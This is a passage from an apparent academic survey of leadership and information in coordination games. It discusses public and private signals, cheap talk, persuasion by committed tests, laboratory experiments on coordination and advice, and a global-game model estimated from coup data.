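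Doubling the private errors to 0.01 brings back multiple equilibria, although private signals are still five times as accurate as the public one. More generally, Hellwig (2002), in *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games*, shows that as all errors shrink, the multiple equilibria of the game with a known state return whenever the public variance shrinks faster than the private standard deviation.

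Market prices are a harder case because traders' private information feeds into them. Morris and Shin acknowledge later work in which this kind of public information restores multiple equilibria. The condition above shows how this can happen. If a price is always a tenth as precise as a private signal, more precise private signals also make the price more precise, and multiple equilibria appear once private errors fall below about 0.03.

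Players' information can also become more similar without becoming public. Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar (2026), in *Similarity of Information in Games*, start from the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank, which many people blamed on depositors reading the same posts on Twitter. Their example has the payoffs used here, with two depositors and three possible signals (bad, middling and good). The set of equilibria grows when a change makes every depositor, whatever his signal, think it more likely that the other saw the same one. Making the two signals more correlated does not always make a larger run possible. The correlation can rise because pairs of opposite signals become rarer and pairs of one middling and one good signal more common, which gives a depositor with a middling signal more reason to expect the other to stay.

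### Why a leader's move works the other way

More precise private information leads to a single outcome when the public signal is fixed, but eliminates that uniqueness when the signal is a leader's move. The table compares a public reading of 0.5, which has an error of 0.2, with the move of a perfectly informed leader who has two followers.

| Private error | Rationalizable outcomes with the public reading | Rationalizable outcomes with the leader's move |
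|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | One | Several |
| 0.10 | One | Several |
| 0.15 | Several | Several |
| 0.20 | Several | One |

A public signal with normally distributed error leaves every state possible, so a player whose private signal is low enough still holds back whatever the others do. Elimination of dominated strategies therefore starts from both low and high signals, and the two bounds meet when private signals are precise enough. When private signals are imprecise, everyone relies mainly on the same public signal and can predict everyone else's estimate. It is then nearly common knowledge that θ is about 0.5, where both outcomes are possible.

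The leader's move only rules out the states in which she would not have acted; it does not pull followers' estimates towards a particular value. Elimination then works only downwards from high signals, and it reaches the lowest signals only if followers are poorly informed.

Suppose a group has no leader, but an automatic test publicly reports whether θ is above 0. After a positive report, each player faces the same problem as a follower whose leader has very many followers and acts at every positive θ. Everyone is therefore sure to act only if σ is above 0.34. If σ is 0.1, acting only on signals above 0.5 is still an equilibrium, as it would be without the test.

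If a leader replaced the test, that hesitation could not be an equilibrium, because she would respond by waiting for a better state, which an automatic test cannot do. So the cut in beliefs explains why precise private information does harm, and the leader's response to her followers explains why the harm appears only when they misjudge one another.

### Clear speakers and good judges

Leaders can also signal by speaking. In *The Qualities of Leadership*, Dewan and Myatt (2008) model party activists who choose which policy to support. Like the players in Morris and Shin's number game, the activists want to pick the right policy θ and to stay close to the others, and they place weight m on unity. They know nothing about θ except what several leaders tell them.

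A leader can fail in two ways. She may misjudge θ, with an error of variance J that all her listeners share. She may also be unclear, so that each listener hears something different, with an error of variance C. Followers give each leader a weight proportional to

1/((1 − m)J + C).

A leader who is perfectly clear but has a J of 1 gives a speech that is as informative about θ as one from a leader whose judgement is perfect but who has a C of 1. Followers still give the clear speaker twice the weight of the good judge if m is 0.5, and five times the weight if m is 0.8, because they can agree with one another when they share a mistake but not when they misunderstand what was said. The clear leader's speech is in effect Morris and Shin's public signal and the good judge's is their private one, and the weights match their formula.

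Whether this extra weight on clear speakers is a mistake depends on what agreement is worth. Followers behave the same way in Morris and Shin's number game and in both of Dewan and Myatt's papers. In Morris and Shin's game, matching others has no value to the group, so followers give too much weight to public information. In *The Qualities of Leadership*, each activist loses by straying from the party's average, and the weights are exactly right. *On the Rhetorical Strategies of Leaders* (Dewan and Myatt, 2009) measures disunity by the distance between each pair of activists. Everyone then gains when others move towards the centre, so followers give clear speakers too little weight. A well-meaning leader with outstanding judgement may do best to say less so that followers hear a clearer speaker.

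A leader who wants an audience may blur her message to hold listeners' attention for longer. Followers with limited time listen only to the clearest speakers, but they quickly understand a very clear speaker and move on to someone else. Dewan and Myatt find that leaders blur their messages less when followers care more about unity.

### Talk that costs nothing

Dewan and Myatt assume that leaders tell the truth. Banerjee, Kim and Mangla (2017), in *Conceal to Coordinate*, ask what a manager can credibly say when lying carries no penalty. The manager and her employees each have a noisy signal of θ, which is either high or low. An employee who invests gets θ if the manager also invests and θ − 1 if she does not. If the manager invests, she gets θ − 1 plus the share of employees who invest. Anyone who does not invest gets 0. The manager may send any message before they all choose whether to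 invest.

If the manager's signal is good enough for her to invest, she wants as many employees as possible to join her, and she would exaggerate to persuade them. They know this, so they can believe only that she will invest. If her signal is too poor for her to invest, their choices do not affect her, and she is indifferent between telling them everything and telling them nothing. The concealment comes from her own investment rather than from a conflict over the project. A manager who shared the employees' interests but made no investment of her own could credibly reveal her whole signal.

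Her credible message therefore gives employees the same information as a leader's opening move would. It can even work better than full honesty. Suppose θ is equally likely to be 1.5 or −0.5 and all signal errors have a standard deviation of 1. Solving the equations in *Conceal to Coordinate* gives these cut-offs.

| What employees learn before they choose | The manager invests on signals above |
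|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 |
| Her exact signal | 0.41 |
| Only that she will invest | 0.25 |

A manager with a signal of 0.3 would discourage her employees by revealing it. If they learn only that her signal is above 0.25, they allow for the chance that it is much higher, and more of them join. But knowing less about the project also hurts them somewhat. In numerical examples, Banerjee and colleagues find that everyone can prefer free talk to full disclosure when the manager's goals are close to the employees'. If she is strongly biased towards joint investment, the employees may do better with full disclosure.

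Free talk guides followers much less reliably than a move does. If the manager gains anything when employees invest without her, she wants them to invest whatever her signal, so they can't believe anything she says. Even without such a gain, there is always an equilibrium in which employees ignore her. In *Conceal to Coordinate*, Banerjee and colleagues set this equilibrium aside by considering only those that are best for her. Kyriazis and Lou's game has no equilibrium in which followers ignore the leader. Employees in Banerjee and colleagues' model also have no stake in what other employees do, so the model leaves out followers' doubts about one another, which make leadership hard.

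In *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025), a regime spends resources to shift citizens' private signals of its strength upwards, and an opposition leader does the same to shift them downwards. Citizens take their signals at face value. Some citizens always attack, and neither side knows how many when it chooses its message. If the regime would survive or fall whatever citizens believed, neither side spends anything. When citizens' beliefs can affect the outcome, both sides spend more if the signals are more precise, because citizens then respond more strongly to a given shift in their signals.

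When the cost of attacking is half the benefit of success, both sides in the paper's solution send the same positive amount of propaganda if the regime is on the brink of collapse. The two messages cancel out, so citizens' signals are right on average and both sides' spending is wasted. This conflicts with the abstract, according to which a regime on the brink sends no propaganda.

Edmond (2007), in *Information Manipulation, Coordination and Regime Change*, finds that propaganda can help a regime survive even when citizens are perfectly rational, provided that their signals are precise enough.

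### Committing to a test in advance

An informed party can avoid some of these problems by committing, before it learns θ, to what it will reveal. Goldstein and Huang (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion in Coordination Games*, consider a policy maker who commits to abandon a regime if its strength is below a set level. When people see that she has not abandoned it, they infer that it is at least that strong and are less likely to attack.

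The software team shows how high such a bar must be. Suppose the team has no leader and its members' estimates have errors of 0.8 hours, or 0.1 on the scale of θ. An adviser can measure the true saving. Before doing so, he commits to announce only whether it is above a bar c. After a pass, members are in the position of followers who know that their leader acts above c, but without her support. The earlier break-even condition becomes

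c + σ(y + φ(y)/Φ(y)) = ½Φ(y), where y = (x − c)/σ.

Everyone is sure to act after a pass if no signal x satisfies this equation. For σ = 0.1, this requires c to be above 0.303, or about 4.4 hours.

Suppose the adviser sets the pass mark at 4.5 hours. The hardest person to convince has a signal of about 5.6 hours. In the worst case, this person expects 46% of colleagues to hold back, and so needs an estimate of θ above 0.46 to switch. A pass raises the estimate to 0.469, just above that threshold, so everyone switches. After a fail nobody does, for the same reason that no follower acts when a leader with a cut-off holds back. The team switches whenever the saving is above 4.5 hours instead of 6, and it loses about 10% of the possible gains instead of 25%.

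| Error in members' own estimates (hours) | Lowest bar that guarantees success (hours) |
|---|---|
| 0.08 | 5.8 |
| 0.4 | 5.1 |
| 0.8 | 4.4 |
| 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 2.4 | 2.4 |
| More than 2.75 | 2.0 |

Precise private information weakens the test, just as it weakens a leader's move.

The adviser has to keep his word. If the saving is 4 hours, he would like to announce a pass, since everyone would then switch and gain 2 hours. But if members expect him to do this, a pass no longer guarantees that they will all switch. A leader who is known to wait for a fixed state faces the same temptation. She can use a somewhat lower bar than the adviser because she also acts, which adds one to the number of people acting.

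Goldstein and Huang's rule works the same way. In the earlier currency example, with an attack costing 0.4 and errors of 0.1, the peg fell whenever its strength was below 0.6. If the policy maker commits to give up every peg weaker than 0.43 and no others, speculators never attack a peg she keeps, so pegs with strengths between 0.43 and 0.6 now survive.

Simple tests of this kind can be the best available. In *Self-Fulfilling Crises and Central Bank Communication*, Galvão and Shalders (2019) find that a central bank facing privately informed agents does best with only two messages, and that this policy keeps a single equilibrium. Inostroza and Pavan (2019) similarly find that, under certain conditions, a pass/fail test is optimal for a designer who is limited to public announcements and expects the worst play consistent with people's information.

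### Repeated tests and promises of news

A designer can also control when people choose. Basak and Zhou (2020), in *Diffusing Coordination Risk*, study people who decide one after another whether to attack, without seeing what earlier people did. From time to time, a public test reveals whether the regime has survived so far. If the tests are frequent enough, nobody attacks after the regime passes one, even if their private signal is very bad.

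Frequent tests work because few people choose between one test and the next, and so few people can bring down only a regime that is already close to falling. For an attack cost of 0.4 and errors of 0.1, the method used for the adviser's test shows that six equal groups, with a test after each, are enough to protect every regime that everyone knows would survive if nobody attacked. Basak and Zhou apply the idea to a borrower, who can prevent panics by spreading repayment dates so that only a few lenders decide at any one time.

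*Informational Puts* (2024) finds that a designer can sometimes get people to take the action she wants without revealing anything, if she credibly promises to release information should they start to move away from it. In equilibrium they do not move away, so she never has to release the information. But if people are so pessimistic that, given their beliefs, her preferred action would be a mistake whatever others do, she must give them precise information early.

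### Telling different people different things

Public announcements have a weakness that private ones can avoid. Suppose two players know only that θ has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being 1.5 and is otherwise equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9. On average θ is about 0.6, so a player who acts alone expects to lose 0.4, and both may hold back. A public announcement rules out this outcome only if it raises their expectation of θ above 1, which it can hardly ever do.

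Suppose a designer who knows θ sends the two players letters with consecutive numbers and tosses a coin to decide who gets the lower one. If θ is 1.5, the numbers are 1 and 2. Otherwise she draws the lower number at random from 2 upwards, with each number slightly less likely than the one before. Whoever gets letter 1 knows that θ is 1.5 and acts. A player with letter 2 thinks the other is at least as likely to have letter 1 as letter 3, so he expects to gain at least 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 by acting, and he acts too. By the same reasoning, a player with letter 3, letter 4 or any later letter also acts.

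Both players therefore act in every state, including 0.3, where a group with precise information and no leader would hold back. Like the private errors in a global game, the letters give each player a rank belief of about 1/2. But they reveal almost nothing about whether θ is 0.3 or 0.9, so the good state can make up for the bad one. The scheme is demanding, though, because the typical letter has a number around 1,000 and its reader has to trust about 1,000 steps of reasoning. The players must also have no good information of their own, or they would know when θ was 0.3.

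*Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation* (2022) derives the best private scheme for someone who wants a regime to survive. Some people learn the regime's true strength, and others receive a signal that slightly overstates it. Public signals always do worse, and the scheme can prevent a coordinated attack in some cases where they are useless. Inostroza and Pavan also find that private messages help by giving people different information. Under their best policy, everyone takes the same action and has no doubt about what others will do, but people still hold different beliefs about the underlying state.

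Disclosure rules can also apply to followers' decisions instead of the state. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026) studies open letters whose signatures stay secret until enough people have signed. If too few sign, nobody learns who did, so signers avoid the main penalty for acting alone. In Cashman's example, people sign when the state is above 0.618, but speak openly only when it is above 0.643. This gain disappears if signing is burdensome enough. The argument also requires a committed group that would reach the required number by itself in the best states, and signers who trust whoever holds the list.

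## Evidence from experiments and field data

Economists have tested many parts of the theory of informed leaders by paying students to play coordination games, but no single study covers the whole theory. Some of these games have no leader. In others, the leader talks instead of acting, or moves first in a game whose conditions everyone already knows.

### How groups behave without a leader

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, compared groups who knew the state exactly with groups whose members each saw it with a private error. The details come from the working paper, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2002), *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*. In 25 sessions in Frankfurt and Barcelona, 345 students played in groups of 15. For each decision, the computer drew a state between 10 and 90. A player who held back got a fixed 20 or 50 points.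 A player who acted got points equal to the state if enough players acted, and nothing otherwise. The higher the state, the fewer players were needed. Players saw the state with an error of up to 10 points either way in 12 sessions, and exactly in the other 13.

Each player made ten such decisions per round. Among players new to the game, 92% of these sets of ten fitted a cut-off strategy and contained no dominated choice. The next table shows the groups' cut-offs.

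| Payoff from holding back | Players needed where joint action just pays | Predicted cut-off with private errors | Observed with private errors | Observed when all knew the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 of 15 | 32 | 29 | 27 |
| 20 | 15 of 15 | 42 | 44 | 40 |
| 50 | 5 of 15 | 61 | 53 | 52 |
| 50 | 8 of 15 | 66 | 55 | 53 |

The cut-offs move with the payoffs in the direction the theory predicts, but the predicted levels are often wrong. When holding back paid 50, groups began to succeed at states just a few points above 50, so they missed far less of the worthwhile range than the theory predicts. They did slightly worse than predicted in the second row, where success at the lowest worthwhile states required all 15 players. A leader can probably help most in situations like that one.

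Private errors made little difference. They raised the cut-off by about 2.5 points on average, and groups who knew the state were no less predictable, although the theory allows several equilibria when the state is known. Many players reported acting when the number on the screen exceeded the safe payoff by some margin, such as 10 or 20, and adjusting the margin with experience. Heinemann and colleagues also cite experiments in which people reason through no more than three levels of beliefs about beliefs. The noise threshold in the leader's game may therefore matter less in practice than in theory, because it can matter only if followers reason fairly carefully about errors.

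The theory predicts behaviour less accurately when players' payoffs differ. Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games with asymmetric players*, found that the global-game solution predicted individual choices less well than a crude rule in which each player assumes that every possible share of the others acting is equally likely.

### An adviser with interests of her own

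Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020), in *Fool Me Once*, studied an informed leader who can only talk. Five investors each choose between a safe 7 points and investing, which pays the number who invest plus the investment's quality, a whole number from 0 to 5. This is the payoff θ + A − 1 on a different scale, with θ = (quality − 2)/4. Here θ runs from −0.5 to 0.75, so nobody gains by investing alone.

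The investors do not know the quality. An adviser gets a reading of it that is right 80% of the time and recommends whether to invest. She earns 10 points if all five invest and 2 otherwise, except at the lowest quality, where she earns 10 only if nobody invests. So when θ is −0.25, she wants everyone to invest even though each investor would lose a point.

The experiment involved 690 people in groups of six. In ten rounds without advice, the share who invested fell from 51% to 25%. The adviser then made recommendations for 20 rounds. If she had cared only about the current round, she would have recommended investing on every reading above the lowest, or about 83% of the time. In the main version of the experiment, advisers recommended investing 56% of the time. Across the four main versions, only 14% of advisers consistently recommended investing on every reading above the lowest. Another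 29% recommended it only when their reading implied that investors could at least break even, and 24% required a still higher reading. The rest followed no clear rule.

Advisers had good reason to recommend investing sparingly, because when a recommendation turned out badly, fewer people invested the next two times that adviser recommended it. The effect carried over to new groups, whose members could see the adviser's record. On average, advisers who had never given bad advice got 4.1 of their five new investors to invest, compared with 2.9 for those who had given bad advice at least twice. Investors were also more willing to follow advisers who seldom recommended investing. This fits the theory, in which a more cautious leader makes her followers bolder, although investors here learned how cautious an adviser was from experience instead of working it out from her payoffs.

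Cooper and colleagues also replaced some advisers with a computer that followed the selfish rule. Investors knew that the rule was fixed but not what it was. They followed 67% of the computer's recommendations, compared with 80% of those from human advisers. With the computer, they earned 6.91 points on average, less than if they had never invested. The computer did not earn significantly more for the adviser than human advisers earned for themselves.

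Even human advice brought investors only 7.17 points on average in the main version, barely more than the 7 points from the safe option. When the adviser's readings were right 90% of the time, investors earned 7.43 points and the adviser earned 6.13, up from 4.74. Cooper and colleagues find that fewer mistakes explain only part of the gain, because investors also trusted the adviser more. This supports the prediction that a leader has more influence when her own information is better.

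### Followers who know what the leader knows

One version of the experiment resembles the case Kyriazis and Lou warn about, in which followers are well informed. Before choosing, investors saw the same reading of the quality as the adviser, so her recommendation gave them no new information about it. They still followed her as much as when only she had the reading. In both versions, an average of 4.0 of the five invested when she recommended it. Investors also earned more when they shared the reading, even after Cooper and colleagues allowed for the better qualities that happened to be drawn in that version.

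Giving followers the leader's information therefore did not weaken her, which is some evidence against the warning. But the investors all saw the same reading and knew that they did, so this version had none of the private errors that cause the difficulty in the leader's game.

The experiment does show that a leader can coordinate people without informing them. Heinemann notes in *Sunspots in Global Games* that, in theory, even a public announcement unrelated to payoffs can do this if the game has several equilibria, but not in a global game with only one. In another experiment, Ziegler compared public and private messages and found that public ones were the most persuasive when receivers wanted to match one another, as theory predicts.

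Hiding information from followers may still help when they are tempted to free-ride, because they then cannot tell when shirking would benefit them. *Leadership and the effective choice of information regime* (2017) describes an experiment in which the leader herself decides whether to withhold information. The game involves both free riding and coordination, so it is more relevant to Komai's theory than to Kyriazis and Lou's.

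### Leaders who move first

At the University of Nottingham, Dong, Montero and Possajennikov (2015), in *Communication, Leadership and Coordination Failure*, compared a leader who suggests an effort level with one who sets an example. They put 252 people into groups of four. Each member chose an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 and received

200 + 6 × (lowest effort in the group) − 5 × (own effort).

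If everyone moves from 0 to 40, each gains 40 points, but anyone who moves alone loses 200. If we consider only these two levels, the game corresponds to one in which everyone knows that θ is about 0.17, but it is harder because a single person who stays at 0 ruins the result for everyone else.

| Group | Groups with a lowest effort of 0 in the tenth round |
|---|---|
| No leader | 32 of 35 |
| Leader suggests an effort | 10 of 14 |
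| Leader chooses her effort first | 9 of 14 |

Leaders helped some new groups but did not rescue groups that had already failed. Twenty-seven groups got a leader after their lowest effort had fallen to 0 over ten leaderless rounds, and none had recovered ten rounds later.

Followers stated in advance how they would respond to each possible effort or suggestion. Most either matched the leader or chose 0 whatever she did, and one follower who always chose 0 was enough to make a group fail. In groups that had failed before, the share of followers who would answer a suggestion of 40 with an effort of 0 rose from about 30% to about 75% over ten rounds. Leaders also contributed to the problem. When they led by suggestion from the start, they proposed an effort of 30 on average in the first round but chose 21 themselves. Over the ten rounds, followers responded more strongly to an example than to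 a suggestion, as one would expect if suggestions don't bind the leader.

The theory allows a leader to fail when followers know the state, and these results show that she often does. They probably overstate the danger for Kyriazis and Lou's leader, who loses only 1/n for each follower who stays out. The results also do not show whether less-informed followers would have behaved differently, since every follower knew the payoffs exactly.

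Arikawa, Suzuki-Löffelholz and Taketa (2005), in *Experimental Analysis on the Role of A Large Speculator in Currency Crises*, tested the effect of a leader's size. At Waseda University in Tokyo, 70 students played in markets with ten units of money, held either by ten small traders with one unit each or by four small traders with one each and a large trader with six. The state lay between 30 and 90, with higher values favouring an attack, and everyone saw it with an error of up to 10.

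Their estimates imply that small traders on their own were equally likely to attack or hold back at a signal of 58, compared with 52 for small traders alongside a large one and 48 for the large trader. Both differences are in the direction that Corsetti and colleagues predict. Under the equal-ranks argument, small traders on their own should have attacked above about 52, so these players were more cautious than the theory implies, whereas most of the groups in Frankfurt and Barcelona were bolder.

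A large trader's arrival seemed to matter more than her departure. When she joined halfway through a session, small traders' cut-off fell by about 8 points. In sessions where she left halfway through, their cut-off was only about 3 points lower with her than without her. The published version, *Experimental analysis on the role of a large speculator in currency crises* (Taketa, Suzuki-Löffelholz and Arikawa, 2009), reports the same asymmetry. But players attacked more readily in the second half of a session in both orders, perhaps because they had already earned money. That alone would exaggerate the effect of an arrival and understate the effect of a departure.

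All the traders chose at the same time and had equally good information, so the experiment cannot show what happens when others see the large trader attack. Arikawa and colleagues also cite an experiment by Cheung and Friedman in which a large speculator made successful attacks more likely, but making the speculator even larger had little further effect.

### An experiment that would test the main prediction

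The claim that precise private information weakens leadership seems to have had no direct test. Such a test would need an informed leader who moves first, followers with private signals, and a comparison between precise and imprecise signals. Cooper and colleagues leave even the study of advice in a global game to future research. A related experiment, which Heinemann co-authored, measured how people weigh public and private signals. The accompanying analysis implies that when coordination is socially valuable, more precise private signals can make a group worse off if its members reason only two levels deep. Brocas and Carrillo (2025), in *Local Signals, Global Stakes*, found that groups with shared goals and noisy information struggle to agree on the right action, but their members share information locally through a network.

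A direct test could use groups of one leader and two followers, where the noise threshold is about 0.17. The computer would draw θ evenly from −0.5 to 1.5, show it to the leader, and give each follower a signal with an error of 0.05 in half the sessions and 0.30 in the rest. Everyone would receive the payoff θ + A − 1 if they acted, plus a fixed sum so that nobody lost money. Each round would contain several independent decisions, as in the experiment by Heinemann and colleagues, to show where the cut-offs lay. Players would change groups every round and learn the results only at the end, because feedback would correct the mistaken beliefs that the failure depends on.

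The table shows what different assumptions imply. The second and third rows give the most hesitant play that each assumption allows. The last row shows the case where a follower believes that the other follower has an even chance of joining and that the leader acts at every positive θ, and where the leader predicts this correctly.

| Assumption | Leader acts above, noise 0.05 | Followers join above, noise 0.05 | Leader acts above, noise 0.30 | Followers join above, noise 0.30 |
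|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | Any signal | 0 | Any signal |
| Unlimited reasoning, no equilibrium | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0 | Any signal |
| Three rounds of reasoning | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.33 | −0.02 |
| Followers treat the other as a coin toss | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.03 |

If equilibrium analysis is right, noise should not affect hesitation. More hesitation with precise signals would therefore support Kyriazis and Lou's concern. Finding no such increase would not refute their theorem, which shows only that hesitation is possible.

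The leader's choices would be more informative than the followers'. Under every assumption except equilibrium, noisy signals make followers bolder because they learn more from the leader's move. But if followers reason crudely, the leader's cut-off hardly changes, and the sharp jump to full efficiency does not occur.

Two additions would help identify the cause of any hesitation. In some sessions, the researchers could tell followers that a computer plays the other follower and always copies the leader. If doubt about the other follower causes the hesitation, followers with clearly positive signals should join in these sessions. The researchers could also ask each follower for the lowest θ at which he thinks the leader acts. With an error of 0.05, a follower who correctly predicts what the other follower will do can justify hesitating only if his answer is about 0.15 or less.

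### Estimating a global game from coups

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know what people believed when they acted. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, try to infer it from coups in about 130 countries between 1950 and 2021. There were coup attempts in 839 of the 10,764 country-years in their data, and 376 of them succeeded. In their model θ is the regime's strength, so a high θ discourages acting. An attempt takes place whenever its expected benefit is positive. Potential participants then each see θ with a private error and decide at the same time whether to join. The regime falls if the share who join is at least θ.

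Baker and colleagues cannot estimate how large the private errors are from records of attempts and outcomes alone, so they add a rough measure of each attempt's size. They assume that conspiracies involve less than 10% of potential participants and popular coups more than 90%. If people knew the regime's strength well, popular coups would nearly always succeed and conspiracies would nearly always fail, so exceptions indicate private error.

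Baker and colleagues estimate that the standard deviation of this error is 1.02 in the simplest version and typically about 1.75 when they include other country characteristics. Unexplained differences in regime strength have a standard deviation of 1 on the same scale. Taken literally, these estimates imply that potential participants know very little and that their noise is far above 0.34, the level beyond which even a very large group would be sure to copy Kyriazis and Lou's leader. But that threshold comes from a game with different payoffs and a flat prior, and Baker and colleagues treat their figure as a relative measure of information quality. All 198 conspiracies failed, which suggests that events may have been labelled conspiracies partly because they failed.

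The model also gives estimates of how history might have differed, based on a smaller sample of 398 coup-years. If every country had been one standard deviation more democratic, there would have been about 7% fewer coups, because a successful coup would have offered less. More reliable information would have left the number of coups and their success rate almost unchanged. It would have reduced failed popular coups from three to about one, but three cases are too few to establish much.

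The model has no leader, and neither do the extensions that Baker and colleagues propose, such as dynamic interactions and spillovers between countries. Adding a leader's signal would require records of who moved first, who saw that move and what they already knew. Even with those records, researchers would have to separate the people the leader persuaded from those who would have come anyway, because a leader is more likely to step forward when she expects a crowd.
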